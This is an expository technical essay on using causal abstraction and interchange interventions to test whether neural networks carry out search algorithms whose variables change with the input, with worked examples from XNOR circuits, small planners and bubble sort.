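# Causal models of planners whose computation changes with the input

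## Search, causal models and how one can describe a network

A planner is a system that chooses an action by working out what its possible actions would lead to. A chess program is a planner because a programmer wrote a search into it and can point to the code that carries it out. Neural networks trained on games and puzzles sometimes act as if they plan too, but nobody wrote a search into them, and their insides are just many numbers that depend on one another. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory that can connect a suspected algorithm to these numbers by representing the algorithm and the network as two systems of causes and effects. The network counts as carrying out the algorithm if deliberate changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

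### How a planner chooses

A planner needs a world model, a goal and a search. In the textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, Sutton and Barto use "model" for anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. The goal ranks outcomes, often by giving each one a number. The search uses the model to predict possible futures and the goal to compare them.

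Suppose a planner at position S can move left or right. It uses its model to find that left leads to position L and right leads to position R. This step, generating the positions that follow from a given one, is called an expansion. The planner then expands L into L1 and L2, and R into R1 and R2. The positions it has considered, each linked to the positions one move further on, form a search tree. This tree has a depth of two, because the planner looks two moves ahead, and a branching factor of two, because it considers two moves at each position.

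Here the planner stops expanding and scores the four positions at the tips of the tree, its leaves. Suppose that L1 scores 3, L2 scores 7, R1 scores 5 and R2 scores 6. The planner will make the next move itself, so L is worth the better of 3 and 7, which is 7, and R is worth 6. These are backed-up values: the worth of a position computed from the worth of the positions after it. Since 7 beats 6, the planner goes left. (If an opponent moved next, the search would pass up the lower score from each pair. L would then be worth 3 and R would be worth 5, and the planner would go right.)

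A table with the single entry "at S, go left" would produce the same move without computing any of this. But if the score of L2 is lowered from 7 to 4, the planner compares 4 with 6 and goes right, while the table still gives left.

### The agent-like structure conjecture

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Later work has mostly taken up the version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022). Wentworth conjectured that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows larger or optimises harder.

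Wentworth uses "search" fairly broadly, for a process that takes in a goal from a wide range of possible goals, returns a plan that does well on it, and has almost no other interaction with the rest of the system. Brute-force search, which lists every action and checks its consequences, is one kind. The conclusion is about internal structure, so Wentworth does not count a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had a model and a search.

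Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, divides agent structure into a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. Arguments about dangerous AI often suppose a model of some particular internal kind, such as a scheming one, and estimate informally how common that kind would be. Altair wants to make such estimates formal. Look-up tables are the obvious obstacle, because for any policy that performs well there could be a table that makes the same choices. But such a table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so its length grows exponentially with time. Altair therefore suggests considering only policies with a short description, or testing policies in new environments for which a table would have no rows. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the least amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its performance,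 running time and length. Altair leaves "amount of agent structure" undefined, and says that the idea is therefore not yet even a conjecture in the mathematical sense. The group's wiki page, *Agent structure problem*, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture", and LessWrong's topic page *Agent-Structure Problem*, last edited in March 2026, still presents it as an open question.

There are theorems about the world-model half. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can pursue goals of up to n successive steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. They offer such an agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals and note which one it pursues. From many such choices they estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

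√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of 0.5, goals of up to 101 steps and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. The result requires goals of more than one step, because the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes put no useful bound on these probabilities.

Here, "contain" means only that the agent's choices determine the model, so a giant table that made the same choices would contain it equally well. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, an assumption Wentworth had already ruled out as too unrealistic. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops this assumption and requires only good average performance. Such an agent's memory must distinguish between histories that require different predictions, at least where its tasks test the difference. This result concerns the agent's internal state,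 so it is closer to what Wentworth wanted, but it does not show that anything in the agent searches.

A planner's parts may not have to be separable. A commenter under Wentworth's essay described an agent that repeatedly samples many world models, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly in response to each. The commenter argued that this agent should arrive at the same plan as one with a distinct model and planner, even though its memory never holds a single world model representing its beliefs.

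Whether a network contains a planner thus depends a good deal on what "contains" means. Wentworth's criterion is statistical. It requires a boundary around the search process that lets through information about the goal and the plan and almost nothing else. Causal abstraction, which neither Wentworth nor Altair applies in these essays, supplies a different criterion, based on interventions. The theory began as a general account of when a simple causal model is faithful to a more detailed one. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose using it to determine when a system carries out a given algorithm, so it could be applied to tree search.

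### Causal models and abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define a causal model as a signature and a mechanism for every variable. The signature lists the variables and the values each can take. A mechanism is a rule that gives a variable's value from the values of others. To run a model without feedback loops, one fixes the inputs and then computes each variable after the ones it depends on. A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants, and everything that depends on those variables is computed from the new values.

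The small search above fits the definition, though it is not one of their examples. Its variables are the four leaf scores, the two backed-up values and the choice. The mechanism for the value of L is "take the larger of the scores of L1 and L2", and the mechanism for the choice is "take the move with the higher backed-up value". An intervention that sets the value of L to 4 makes the planner go right but leaves the leaf scores at 3 and 7, because effects only run forward.

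An alignment relates two causal models, a detailed one called L in the theory (unrelated to the position L above) and a simple one called H. L might be a neural network with one variable for each neuron. The alignment sorts the variables of L into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of H, plus a leftover group that H ignores. For each variable of H, it also has a map that turns the values in the corresponding group into a value of that variable. A map can leave some combinations of L's values untranslated, but it must be able to produce every value that the variable of H can take.

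Taken together, the maps translate a complete state of L into a complete state of H. Write τ for this translation. They also translate interventions on whole groups in L into interventions on variables of H, and ω stands for that. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i)),

where "Solve" gives the values that all the variables take when the model runs. The left side intervenes on the detailed model and then translates the result. The right side translates the intervention first and then carries it out on the simple model. Both routes must end in the same place. Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, traces the general condition to Rubenstein and colleagues, who did not require the simple model's variables to correspond to separate groups. Beckers and Halpern thought this too permissive for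 most purposes and added the grouping.

### A circuit and a network that implements it

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to judge whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists have given versions of this task to infants and chimpanzees to test abstract thought.

The simple model is a circuit of XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is the XNOR of A1 and A2, B2 is the XNOR of A3 and A4, and the output C is the XNOR of B1 and B2.

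The detailed model is a neural network with thirteen variables: four inputs (X1 to X4), two layers of four hidden units (H1 to H4 and G1 to G4) and an output Y. Each unit applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2), H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1), H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4), H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
- G1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4), G2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2), G3 = ReLU(H1 + H2), G4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)
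- Y = ReLU(G1 + G2 − 0.99·G3 − 0.99·G4)

If the minus signs in the last line were plus signs, two pairs that both fail to match would give Y = 1.98, and the network would give the wrong answer.

The alignment matches each A with the corresponding X, B1 with the group {H1, H2}, B2 with {H3, H4} and C with Y. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover group. B1 counts as 1 when H1 and H2 are equal, B2 counts as 1 when H3 and H4 are equal, and C counts as 1 when Y is 0 or less. H1 and H2 are both 0 when the first pair matches; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0.

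These maps have to be partial. If we set H1 and H2 both to 1, they would be equal, and a careless translation would give B1 = 1. With a matching second pair, the circuit would predict C = 1, but the network gives Y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which translates to C = 0. No input puts H1 and H2 in that state, and the theory does not translate it.

An intervention can use only states that do occur by taking them from other runs. An interchange intervention runs a system on one input, the base, while setting part of the system to the value it has when the system runs on another input, the source. For example, if the base is 0, 0, 1, 0 and the source is 1, 0, 1, 1, we can copy the value of the part that corresponds to B1 from the source run into the base run.

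| | Base | Source | Base, with B1's part from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: H1, H2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Network: H3, H4 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Network: G1 to G4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Network: Y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Y translated into C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit: B1, B2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Circuit: C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answer is 0 on both of the original inputs. The circuit predicts that the mixture of the two will give 1, because neither pair now counts as matching. The network does give 1, which it could not have done by repeating the answer from either run.

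Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions for which the simple model predicts the network's output correctly. The experimenter must choose which interventions to include and how to weight them. The 16 possible inputs here give 256 combinations of base and source for B1, and the circuit predicts the output correctly for all of them. Geiger and colleagues checked a larger hand-built network for the same task by computer. That network compares shapes of three kinds, so it has 81 possible inputs. The check also covered the 81³ (531,441) interventions that take B1's part from one source and B2's part from another. If the base and the source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

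That reduced measure can badly mislead. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit that gives the same answers as the first. One of its inner variables, D1, records whether the first pair matches. The other, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. If this second circuit is the system under study and B1 is matched with D1, ordinary accuracy is 100%. But D1 has no effect on the output, so replacing its value with one from another run doesn't change the answer. In the XNOR circuit, the same replacement for B1 changes the answer whenever the base and the source differ in B1. With all inputs equally likely, they differ half the time, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 50%.

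In trained networks, unlike the hand-built one, a quantity like B1 tends to be spread over many neurons that also carry other quantities. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier work found no grouping of neurons that would align the XNOR circuit with a network trained on the equality task. Rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer was enough to reveal one. After the rotation, the variables to be grouped are directions in the layer's activity, each involving many neurons. An interchange intervention then copies over the activity along some of those directions and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged.

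## Why a search algorithm has no fixed list of variables

The XNOR circuit computes the same intermediate quantities on every input, so we can list its variables before it runs. The planner that chose between L and R also had a fixed list, but only because it always expanded both positions and then stopped. Many search programs choose which positions to expand as they run, so the set of intermediate quantities they compute depends on the input. This does not fit the standard definition of a causal model, which requires a fixed list of variables.

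### Where the definitions fix the list

Geiger and colleagues define a signature as containing "a fixed set of variables", and the rest of the theory builds on that set. Running a model gives a value to every variable in the set, and a hard intervention does not change the set. The theory also has a much broader operation, the interventional, which can turn old mechanisms into new ones in any way. On the XNOR circuit, for example, an interventional could turn a gate into an AND gate, or make it depend on all four inputs instead of two. But as Geiger, Harding and Icard define it, an interventional always produces a model over the same variables as the original, so it cannot add one.

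Alignments and interchange interventions also require a fixed list of variables. An alignment uses the same groups for every input. An interchange intervention copies a variable's value from one run into another, so the variable has to exist in both runs.

Recent work still assumes that an algorithm's variables are fixed in advance. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) and *Parasite Features* (2026) both represent an algorithm as a graph without loops, with a given set of input, inner and output nodes. *PLOT* (2026), a method for finding where a network stores an algorithm's variables, starts from a list of variables, Z1 to Zm, and looks for matching sites in the network, each with a specified location. Such a list must be complete before the run begins, but it can be infinite. Geiger and colleagues model a sorting algorithm with infinitely many variables, most of them empty on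 any given input.

*A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) notes that causal graphs are equivalent to straight-line programs, which are finite sequences of basic operations without conditional branches or loops. Every line of such a program runs exactly once, so every line can be a variable. A line inside a loop may run any number of times, and a line inside a branch may not run at all. The paper concludes that causal graphs cannot express models with an unknown number of variables, and it offers a programming language for causal reasoning instead.

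Like a simulation of a car crash, a search program contains a branch and calls itself as many times as the input requires. To find the value of a position, it checks whether it should look further. If not, it returns a quick score. If so, it finds the values of the next positions in the same way and returns the best of them.

A causal graph is equivalent to a straight-line program only if each mechanism is a basic operation. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows a mechanism to be any function, so a causal graph can give the same answers as a search by using the entire search as the mechanism for a single variable. The difficulty is in giving each step of the search its own variable when the steps differ from input to input.

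### One planner, two inputs

Suppose a planner can move left to position L or right to position R, and gives them quick scores of 3 and 5. It checks whether each position is settled, as a chess program checks for pending captures before relying on a score. A settled position's value is its quick score. If a position is unsettled, the planner expands it to the two positions that follow and takes the higher of their scores as its value. R is settled on both of the inputs below.

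On input A, L is settled too, so the search stops, and the planner compares 3 with 5 and goes right. It never evaluates the positions after L, LL and LR, which would have scored 4 and 2. On input B, L is unsettled, so the planner expands it. LL scores 7 and LR scores 1, so L is worth 7 and the planner goes left.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Quick scores of L and R | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| L is expanded | no | yes |
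| Score of LL | not computed (would be 4) | 7 |
| Score of LR | not computed (would be 2) | 1 |
| Value of L | 3 | 7 |
| Value of R | 5 | 5 |
| Choice | R | L |

Now take A as the base and B as the source, and try three interchange interventions.

We can copy the value of L from one run to the other because both runs compute it, although in different ways. If we replace the 3 in the run on A with the 7 from the run on B, the planner compares 7 with 5 and goes left. Copying the 3 into the run on B makes the planner go right.

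The score of LL is 7 on input B, but nothing in the run on A corresponds to it, so it is unclear what copying the 7 into that run should do. Perhaps it should have no effect, and the planner should still go right. Or perhaps L should now be worth 7, because a position that follows it scores 7, and the planner should go left. A list of what the planner computed on A gives no reason to prefer either answer. A network always produces some output after we alter it, but the simple model gives no prediction to compare with that output. In the opposite direction there is no value to copy, because the planner never computed a score for LL on input A.

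The fact "L is expanded" is true on B and false on A. If we make it true on A, the planner generates LL and LR, which were not part of the original run. An interchange intervention copies only this fact and computes everything after it from the base input, so the new positions get A's scores of 4 and 2. L is then worth 4, and the planner still goes right. A test of only the final choice could not distinguish a network that expanded L from one in which the intervention had no effect. To distinguish them, we would need a different base, such as one where LL would score 6.

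A variable that exists in one run of a search algorithm may be absent from another, and it may be unclear which variables in the two runs match. An intervention may also change which variables exist. A network may use the same units for different positions, which makes a fixed alignment between units and variables impossible.

### Absent variables

We cannot give LL an ordinary number on input A. If we used zero, for example, we could not distinguish a position that the planner never examined from one that it examined and scored at zero. In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) discuss a similar case, in which a radar screen shows blips from an unknown number of aircraft. They want a single model that can assess claims such as "if there were more than 100 aircraft, the radar would miss at least one". One of its variables might be the location of the 77th aircraft,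 which would take the value "undefined" if there were fewer than 77. They note, however, that usable causal models typically assume a fixed, finite set of variables.

LL is absent in a weaker sense than the 77th aircraft. On input A, the position exists in the game but the planner has not computed its score. If we made it do so, it would get 4. On some other input, the move from L to LL might be illegal, so there would be no score to compute. Using the single label "absent" for both cases would hide this difference.

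### Matching variables between runs

LL on one input matches LL on another if we name positions by the moves that lead to them, but we could also name them by the order in which the planner reaches them. Suppose that on a third input the planner expands R instead of L and finds RL and RR. RL then matches LL on input B by order, since each is the first position that the expansion produced, but it matches nothing on input B by moves. In games where different sequences of moves lead to the same position, naming by moves also gives one position several names.

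Programmers face this problem when they compare a failing run of a program with a successful one. They copy values from the failing run into the successful one to see which of them cause the failure, which is very close to an interchange intervention. Counting executions isn't a reliable way to match steps between the runs because, according to Purdue University's *Execution Indexing and Its Application in Debugging*, the nth execution of an instruction in one run is unlikely to correspond to the nth in another.

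*Memory Indexing* (Sumner and Zhang, 2010) instead matches steps by their place in the program's nested structure. It names each step by the path that leads to it, such as "function F, true branch of statement 5, statement 7", and names each piece of memory that the program requests while running by the point of the request. If a piece exists only in the failing run, the successful run must set it up before anything can go into it. *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages via Transformational Compilation* (Wingate and colleagues) similarly names a program's random choices by their position in the run. In a search that calls itself once for each position, such a path roughly follows the moves, so this approach favours matching LL with LL.

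Sumner and Zhang do not think any general procedure can find the best match between two runs, because the best match depends on what the program means. In one of their examples, two runs each build a list of four values, but in the failing run every value is one too high. A method that minimizes differences pairs the second item of the good list with the first item of the bad one, and so on. The bad list then appears to have lost an item at the front and gained one at the end, when it has the right shape and four wrong values. A match between two search trees could go wrong in the same way, and an experimenter might then conclude that the tree has the wrong structure when only a score is wrong.

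Language models raise a simpler version of the problem, because the same position in two texts may have different roles. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by dividing texts into labelled spans. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another then both count as the subject, although they differ in length. Either a person or a language model can choose the labels. However, the method requires the texts to have the same spans in the same order, whereas two search trees may have different numbers of parts.

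### Interventions that create variables

Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, wants models in which a supposition can change which variables are included, and how many. His examples include a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts at 1 and moves forward by 1 at each step. The hare starts at 0, and at each step it has a 1 in 4 chance of jumping forward by between 1 and 7. The program runs until the hare catches up.

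| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hare, as observed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hare, if it had not jumped at time 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the observed run, the program stops at time 3. If we set the hare's place at time 1 to 0 and keep its later jump of 3, the hare is still behind at time 3. The program therefore continues to time 4, for which the observed run has no variables. The tortoise is then at 5, so the hare has to jump by at least 2. The chance of this is 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

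Setting "L is expanded" to true on input A extends the run in the same way, except that the input determines the scores of LL and LR, and the hare's next jump is a new random draw. If the model's list contains only the variables that the original run used, neither change fits the definition of an intervention.

New variables can also break a basic property of interventions. Hard interventions on two different variables have the same result in either order, and Geiger and colleagues require this of any set of operations meant to behave like hard interventions. Suppose an intervention on an absent variable does nothing. If we set LL to 7 on input A and then make "L is expanded" true, the expansion creates LL with its own score of 4, and the planner goes right. If we expand L before setting LL to 7, the planner goes left. We could avoid this by delaying the intervention on LL until LL appears,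 but then we need a name for LL before it exists.

### Units that serve several positions

A network can use the same group of units for different positions. Suppose one group holds the score of LL on input B and the score of RL on an input where the planner expands R. The groups in an alignment cannot overlap, so we can assign these units to LL or RL but not both, and either choice will be wrong on some inputs. Treating the same units at different time steps as different variables doesn't help if the network examines LL and RL at the same step of different runs. The assumption that a variable has the same location on every input goes back at least to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), where an interchange intervention uses the same location in both runs.

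*InversionView* (2024) examines a character-counting network that poses a similar problem, because the relevant characters are in different places in different texts. One option is to draw a single circuit for all inputs, in which every place in the text feeds into one node that may do something complicated. The other is to draw a separate circuit for each input, which takes a lot of computing and leaves unexplained how the network forms the right circuit each time. For the planner, the first option would be one variable for the value of L, with any search hidden in its mechanism, and the second would be one causal model for A and another for B.

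Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each connection in a network one score for the whole text. But a connection can push the output one way at one position in the text and the opposite way at another, and these effects can cancel in the score. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with and without this cancellation. In the top 1%, 17.1% of the connections differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method on different data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 7–13% of the connections' estimated influence cancelled out across five models. Its circuits still include or exclude each connection for the whole text, so they cannot show whether different inputs use the same connection at different positions.

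An experimenter can see which word is at each place in a text. A planner's shifting assignments would be harder to track, because nobody can directly see which game position a group of units represents at a given moment.

### The network is already a fixed causal model

Arguably, none of this is a problem with the network, since an ordinary network has a fixed, finite set of units, and every unit has a value on every input. The larger hand-built network for the equality task, for instance, is a causal model with 8 input neurons, 24 intermediate ones and 2 outputs, whichever shapes it compares. We can always copy activity from a run on B into a run on A and observe the output. Even a program with loops can have fixed variables if we describe it at a low enough level. For a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest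 treating the tape's cells as variables. An intervention then sets a cell to some value and prevents the machine from rewriting it.

If the network is fixed, it can carry out only a limited range of searches, and the difficulty may lie only in how we describe the algorithm. We could define enough variables for the largest possible search and leave the unused ones empty. Or we could choose variables that have a value at every stage of any search, such as "the position being examined" and "the best score so far". These could have a constant location in the network even if LL and RL did not.

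However, a fixed list of units doesn't by itself describe a search. A tape cell might hold the score of LL in one run and part of a move in another. We could know the effect of every intervention on that cell without knowing that the machine was searching. Causal abstraction has to connect the units to a simpler model, and the set of variables in that model changes with the input.

Some networks also perform more computation on some inputs than on others. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studies networks that vary the amount of computation by token (a word or part of a word). For a task involving graphs, it tests how closely this amount follows features of a search, such as its current depth and the number of nodes in its queue. The number of intermediate values such a network computes can vary even though its weights are fixed. Setting a maximum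 number of steps would give a fixed list of variables, but many of them would go unused on most inputs.

The best score so far and the first move that led to it are enough variables to describe a planner that makes every move itself. But if an opponent moves in between, a planner that follows one line of play at a time has to store a best score for each unfinished level of the tree. The number of these scores grows with the depth of the search, so the list of variables is fixed only if we limit the depth in advance. It is an open question whether every search that a fixed network can carry out has a fixed description that we would still recognise as a search.

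## First view: allow for the largest search and leave unused variables empty

The planner in the example never scores LL on input A, so a list of what it computed there has no place for LL. One remedy is to list LL for every input and give it a value that means "not used" when the planner doesn't score it. The standard theory already permits this, because a signature has to be fixed but can be as large as we like, and a variable's possible values can include an empty value, ⊥. If the signature has enough variables for the largest search the planner could carry out, every run is a run of the same causal model, though the number of empty variables may differ. Alignments, interventions and interchange intervention accuracy then need no new definitions.

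### A sorting algorithm with infinitely many variables

Geiger and colleagues work through an example of this kind using bubble sort instead of a search algorithm. Bubble sort puts a list of numbers in order by passing through it repeatedly. On each pass, it compares the first two items and swaps them if the left one is larger, then does the same with the second and third, and so on to the end. It stops after a pass with no swaps.

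The length of the list and the number of passes both vary with the input, so the model has infinitely many variables, arranged in rows. Row 1 holds the input, and each later row holds the list after one more pass. Variables beyond the end of the list hold ⊥, like blank squares on a Turing machine's tape. When two successive rows are identical, they contain the sorted list.

The model has three kinds of variable. X(j, i) is the item at place i in row j. Z(j, i) is the result of the i-th comparison in the pass that starts from row j, and Y(j, i) is the number that the pass carries to the right after that comparison.

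The printed rules contain two errors. The rules for X and for the first comparison use "true" to mean that the carried number is larger than the next item, but the general rules for Y and Z use it to mean that the next item is larger. The rule for Z(j, i) also refers to Y(j, i), which depends on Z(j, i). It should refer to Y(j, i − 1). If we correct only the reference to Y and start from 3, 1, 2, the second row is 1, 3, ⊥, and the 2 is lost.

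Giving "true" a single meaning is still not enough, because the rule for X puts ⊥ wherever there is no next item to compare. This leaves no place for the last item, so each row is one item shorter than the row before. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, then 1, then nothing, so the first two rows that match are both empty.

These are slips in the formulas, and the method survives them. In a consistent version, Y(j, 0) stands for X(j, 1), the number the pass starts with, and the rules are:

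- Z(j, i) is true if Y(j, i − 1) > X(j, i + 1) and false if not. It is ⊥ if either number is ⊥.
- Y(j, i) is Y(j, i − 1) if Z(j, i) is true, X(j, i + 1) if it is false, and ⊥ if it is ⊥.
- X(j + 1, i) is X(j, i + 1) if Z(j, i) is true, and Y(j, i − 1) otherwise.

The word "otherwise" in the last rule covers the end of the list. When no item is left to compare, the pass puts down the number it is carrying. It then carries nothing, so the remaining places stay empty. On 3, 1, 2, the model runs as follows.

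| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, X | 3 | 1 | 2 | ⊥ |
| Row 1, Z | true (3 > 1) | true (3 > 2) | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Row 1, Y | 3 | 3 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Row 2, X | 1 | 2 | 3 | ⊥ |
| Row 2, Z | false (1 < 2) | false (2 < 3) | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Row 2, Y | 2 | 3 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Row 3, X | 1 | 2 | 3 | ⊥ |

Row 3 repeats row 2, so the answer is 1, 2, 3.

The program would stop here, but the model has a row 4, a row 5 and so on, all holding 1, 2, 3. These extra rows hold copies, unlike the extra places within a row, which are empty. The copies matter when we intervene. If we set the first item of row 7 to 9, row 7 becomes 9, 2, 3, and rows 8 and 9 agree on 2, 3, 9. Rows 2 and 3 still agree on 1, 2, 3, so the model now contains two answers. A program that had stopped after row 3 would give 1, 2, 3. To match it, the model needs a rule that empties every row after the first two that agree,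 or one that always reads the answer from the earliest such pair. Enlarging the signature alone doesn't determine what an intervention on an unused variable should do, so we have to specify that in the rules.

### From every comparison to input and output

Geiger and colleagues then simplify the model in three steps, each of which gives a causal abstraction of the model before it.

First they leave out Y and Z, so that each row depends directly on the previous one. An item in the new row is then the smaller of two numbers: the next item in the old row, and the largest item up to and including the same place. In symbols,

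X(j + 1, i) = min( X(j, i + 1), max( X(j, 1), …, X(j, i) ) ),

except that the last place receives the largest item of all. (The printed formula reduces to the smaller of X(j, i) and X(j, i + 1), which would turn 3, 1, 2 into a list that starts 1, 1.)

Next they merge all the rows after the first, place by place. The value of the new variable for place 1 is the whole history of that place after row 1. For the list 3, 2, 1, which needs one more pass than 3, 1, 2, this history is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The merged model is cyclic. The value at place 1 in row 3 depends on the value at place 2 in row 2, and the value at place 2 in row 3 depends on the value at place 1 in row 2, so the two histories depend on each other. We can therefore no longer compute the variables one after another. A solution is a set of histories that together form a single run of the algorithm.

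Finally, they replace each history with the number it converges to. For the input 3, 2, 1, the histories become 1, 2 and 3, and the resulting model simply turns unsorted lists into sorted ones.

That last model is true of every correct sorting algorithm, so evidence that a network uses bubble sort would have to come from the more detailed models, where an intervention can change an item between passes. The second step also has a technical problem. The paper's hard interventions set only finitely many variables, but setting a whole history means setting one variable in each of infinitely many rows. Limiting the number of rows removes the problem.

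### A padded model of search

Geiger and colleagues do not apply this method to planners, but it carries over. We choose a greatest depth and list every position within it, naming each by the moves that lead there. A causal model with variables for all these positions, most of them empty on a typical input, is a padded model. It can have three variables for each position n:

- E(n) records whether the planner expands n. At the greatest depth it is always false.
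- Q(n) is the quick score of n.
- V(n) is the value of n. If E(n) is false, V(n) equals Q(n). If E(n) is true, V(n) is the highest value among the positions one move further on, ignoring any that are empty.

All three are ⊥ if the planner did not expand the position before n. In the example, R is worth 5 on both inputs, and the planner expands L only on input B.

| Input | Intervention | V(LL) | V(LR) | V(L) | Choice |
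|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | ⊥ | ⊥ | 3 | R |
| A | set E(L) to true | 4 | 2 | 4 | R |
| A | set V(LL) to 7 | 7 | ⊥ | 3 | R |
| A | both of these | 7 | 2 | 7 | L |
| B | none | 7 | 1 | 7 | L |
| B | set E(L) to false | ⊥ | ⊥ | 3 | R |
| B | set V(LL) to ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 | 1 | R |

On input A, setting LL to 7 without expanding L changes nothing, because V(L) depends on later positions only if E(L) is true. Copying the score of LL from B to A had no clear meaning when LL was missing from the run on A, but the model now makes a definite prediction that we can test on a network. The order of the interventions also no longer matters, since L is worth 7 and the planner goes left whether we expand L before or after setting LL to 7.

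The last row of the table shows that some of these predictions depend on a convention. Copying LL's empty value from A into the run on B makes L worth 1, as if the move to LL were illegal, but on A the planner just hadn't examined it. We could use two different empty values, one for "not examined" and one for "no such position", and let the first make V(L) empty as well. The theory allows either rule, but they give different predictions about the network, so an experimenter should choose one before running the test.

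A network's units always hold some number, so the alignment has to translate some patterns of activity into ⊥. Geiger and colleagues describe building this translation by running the network and the simple model on the same inputs and giving each pattern in the network the value that the corresponding variable has in the simple model. If the same pattern occurs on one input where LL is empty and on another where LL is 4, no translation exists and the alignment fails. So a claim that a variable is empty can be shown to be wrong, although empty variables can also inflate accuracy scores.

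Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried something similar on GPT-2 small. They trained it to add three numbers between 1 and 10 and looked for intermediate results in each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4 they could locate each of the three numbers separately, and at layer 11 only the full sum. In between, a causal model with a variable for the sum of the first two numbers correctly predicted the results of some interchange interventions but not others. They concluded that a single layer represents different quantities on different inputs. They therefore combined several causal models into one that uses different inner variables on different inputs, and none on some. On this task and another in Boolean logic, the combined models explained more inputs than the single models at every level of accuracy.

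An inner variable that the combined model does not use on some input is in effect empty. Pîslar and colleagues learn from the network's behaviour which inputs should use which variables. In a padded model of search, the hypothesis itself has to predict this through the rule for E(n), which makes it riskier and more informative.

### How many variables a search needs

The obvious objection to padding is its size. If a planner considers b moves at each position and looks up to d moves ahead, the number of positions in the full tree is

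1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

With four moves from each position and a maximum depth of nine, the largest search tree has 349,525 positions. At three variables per position, the causal model has more than a million variables, even if the planner expands only a few dozen positions on any one input.

A few formulas define all these variables, as they do for bubble sort, so nobody has to write them out. To predict the result of one intervention, we need to compute only the variables in use. The difficulty is in the alignment, which must give every variable of the simple model its own group of at least one network unit. A network with fewer than 349,525 units, counting each unit once per time step, has too few to give each position its own. Rotating a layer's coordinates does not help, because it changes the directions without increasing their number.

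However, this count is for one particular algorithm. Suppose the planner moves through a maze on a 10×10 board, going up, down, left or right. In the full tree, "up, then right" and "right, then up" are different positions, although both lead to the same square. The tree's 349,525 positions cover at most 100 squares. Another algorithm could store four numbers for each square, rating the move in each direction. It could update all of them at once from the neighbouring squares, and after nine updates they would reflect routes up to nine moves long. A causal model of this algorithm needs 100 × 4 × 9 = 3,600 variables, about a hundredth of the number of positions in the tree.

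An experiment could tell the two models apart, because changing one position's value in the tree affects a single route, while changing a square's number affects every route that passes through that square afterwards. The smaller model is therefore a rival hypothesis about the planner, not just a more compact way of writing the tree. It also has a narrower use. In a maze, the planner's square determines the whole position, but when there are objects to push around, the position also depends on where they are, and four numbers per square can no longer represent an exact search.

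A third option is to name each variable by the step of the search at which the planner uses it. Giving each pass of a loop its own set of variables is called unrolling. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention it as a way to turn a system with feedback into one without feedback, by following the system through time. Suppose a search examines at most 200 positions and looks at most nine moves ahead. At each step, the model records the position under examination, its score, whether the planner expands it, and a best score for each of up to nine unfinished levels. That makes 12 variables per step and 2,400 in all.

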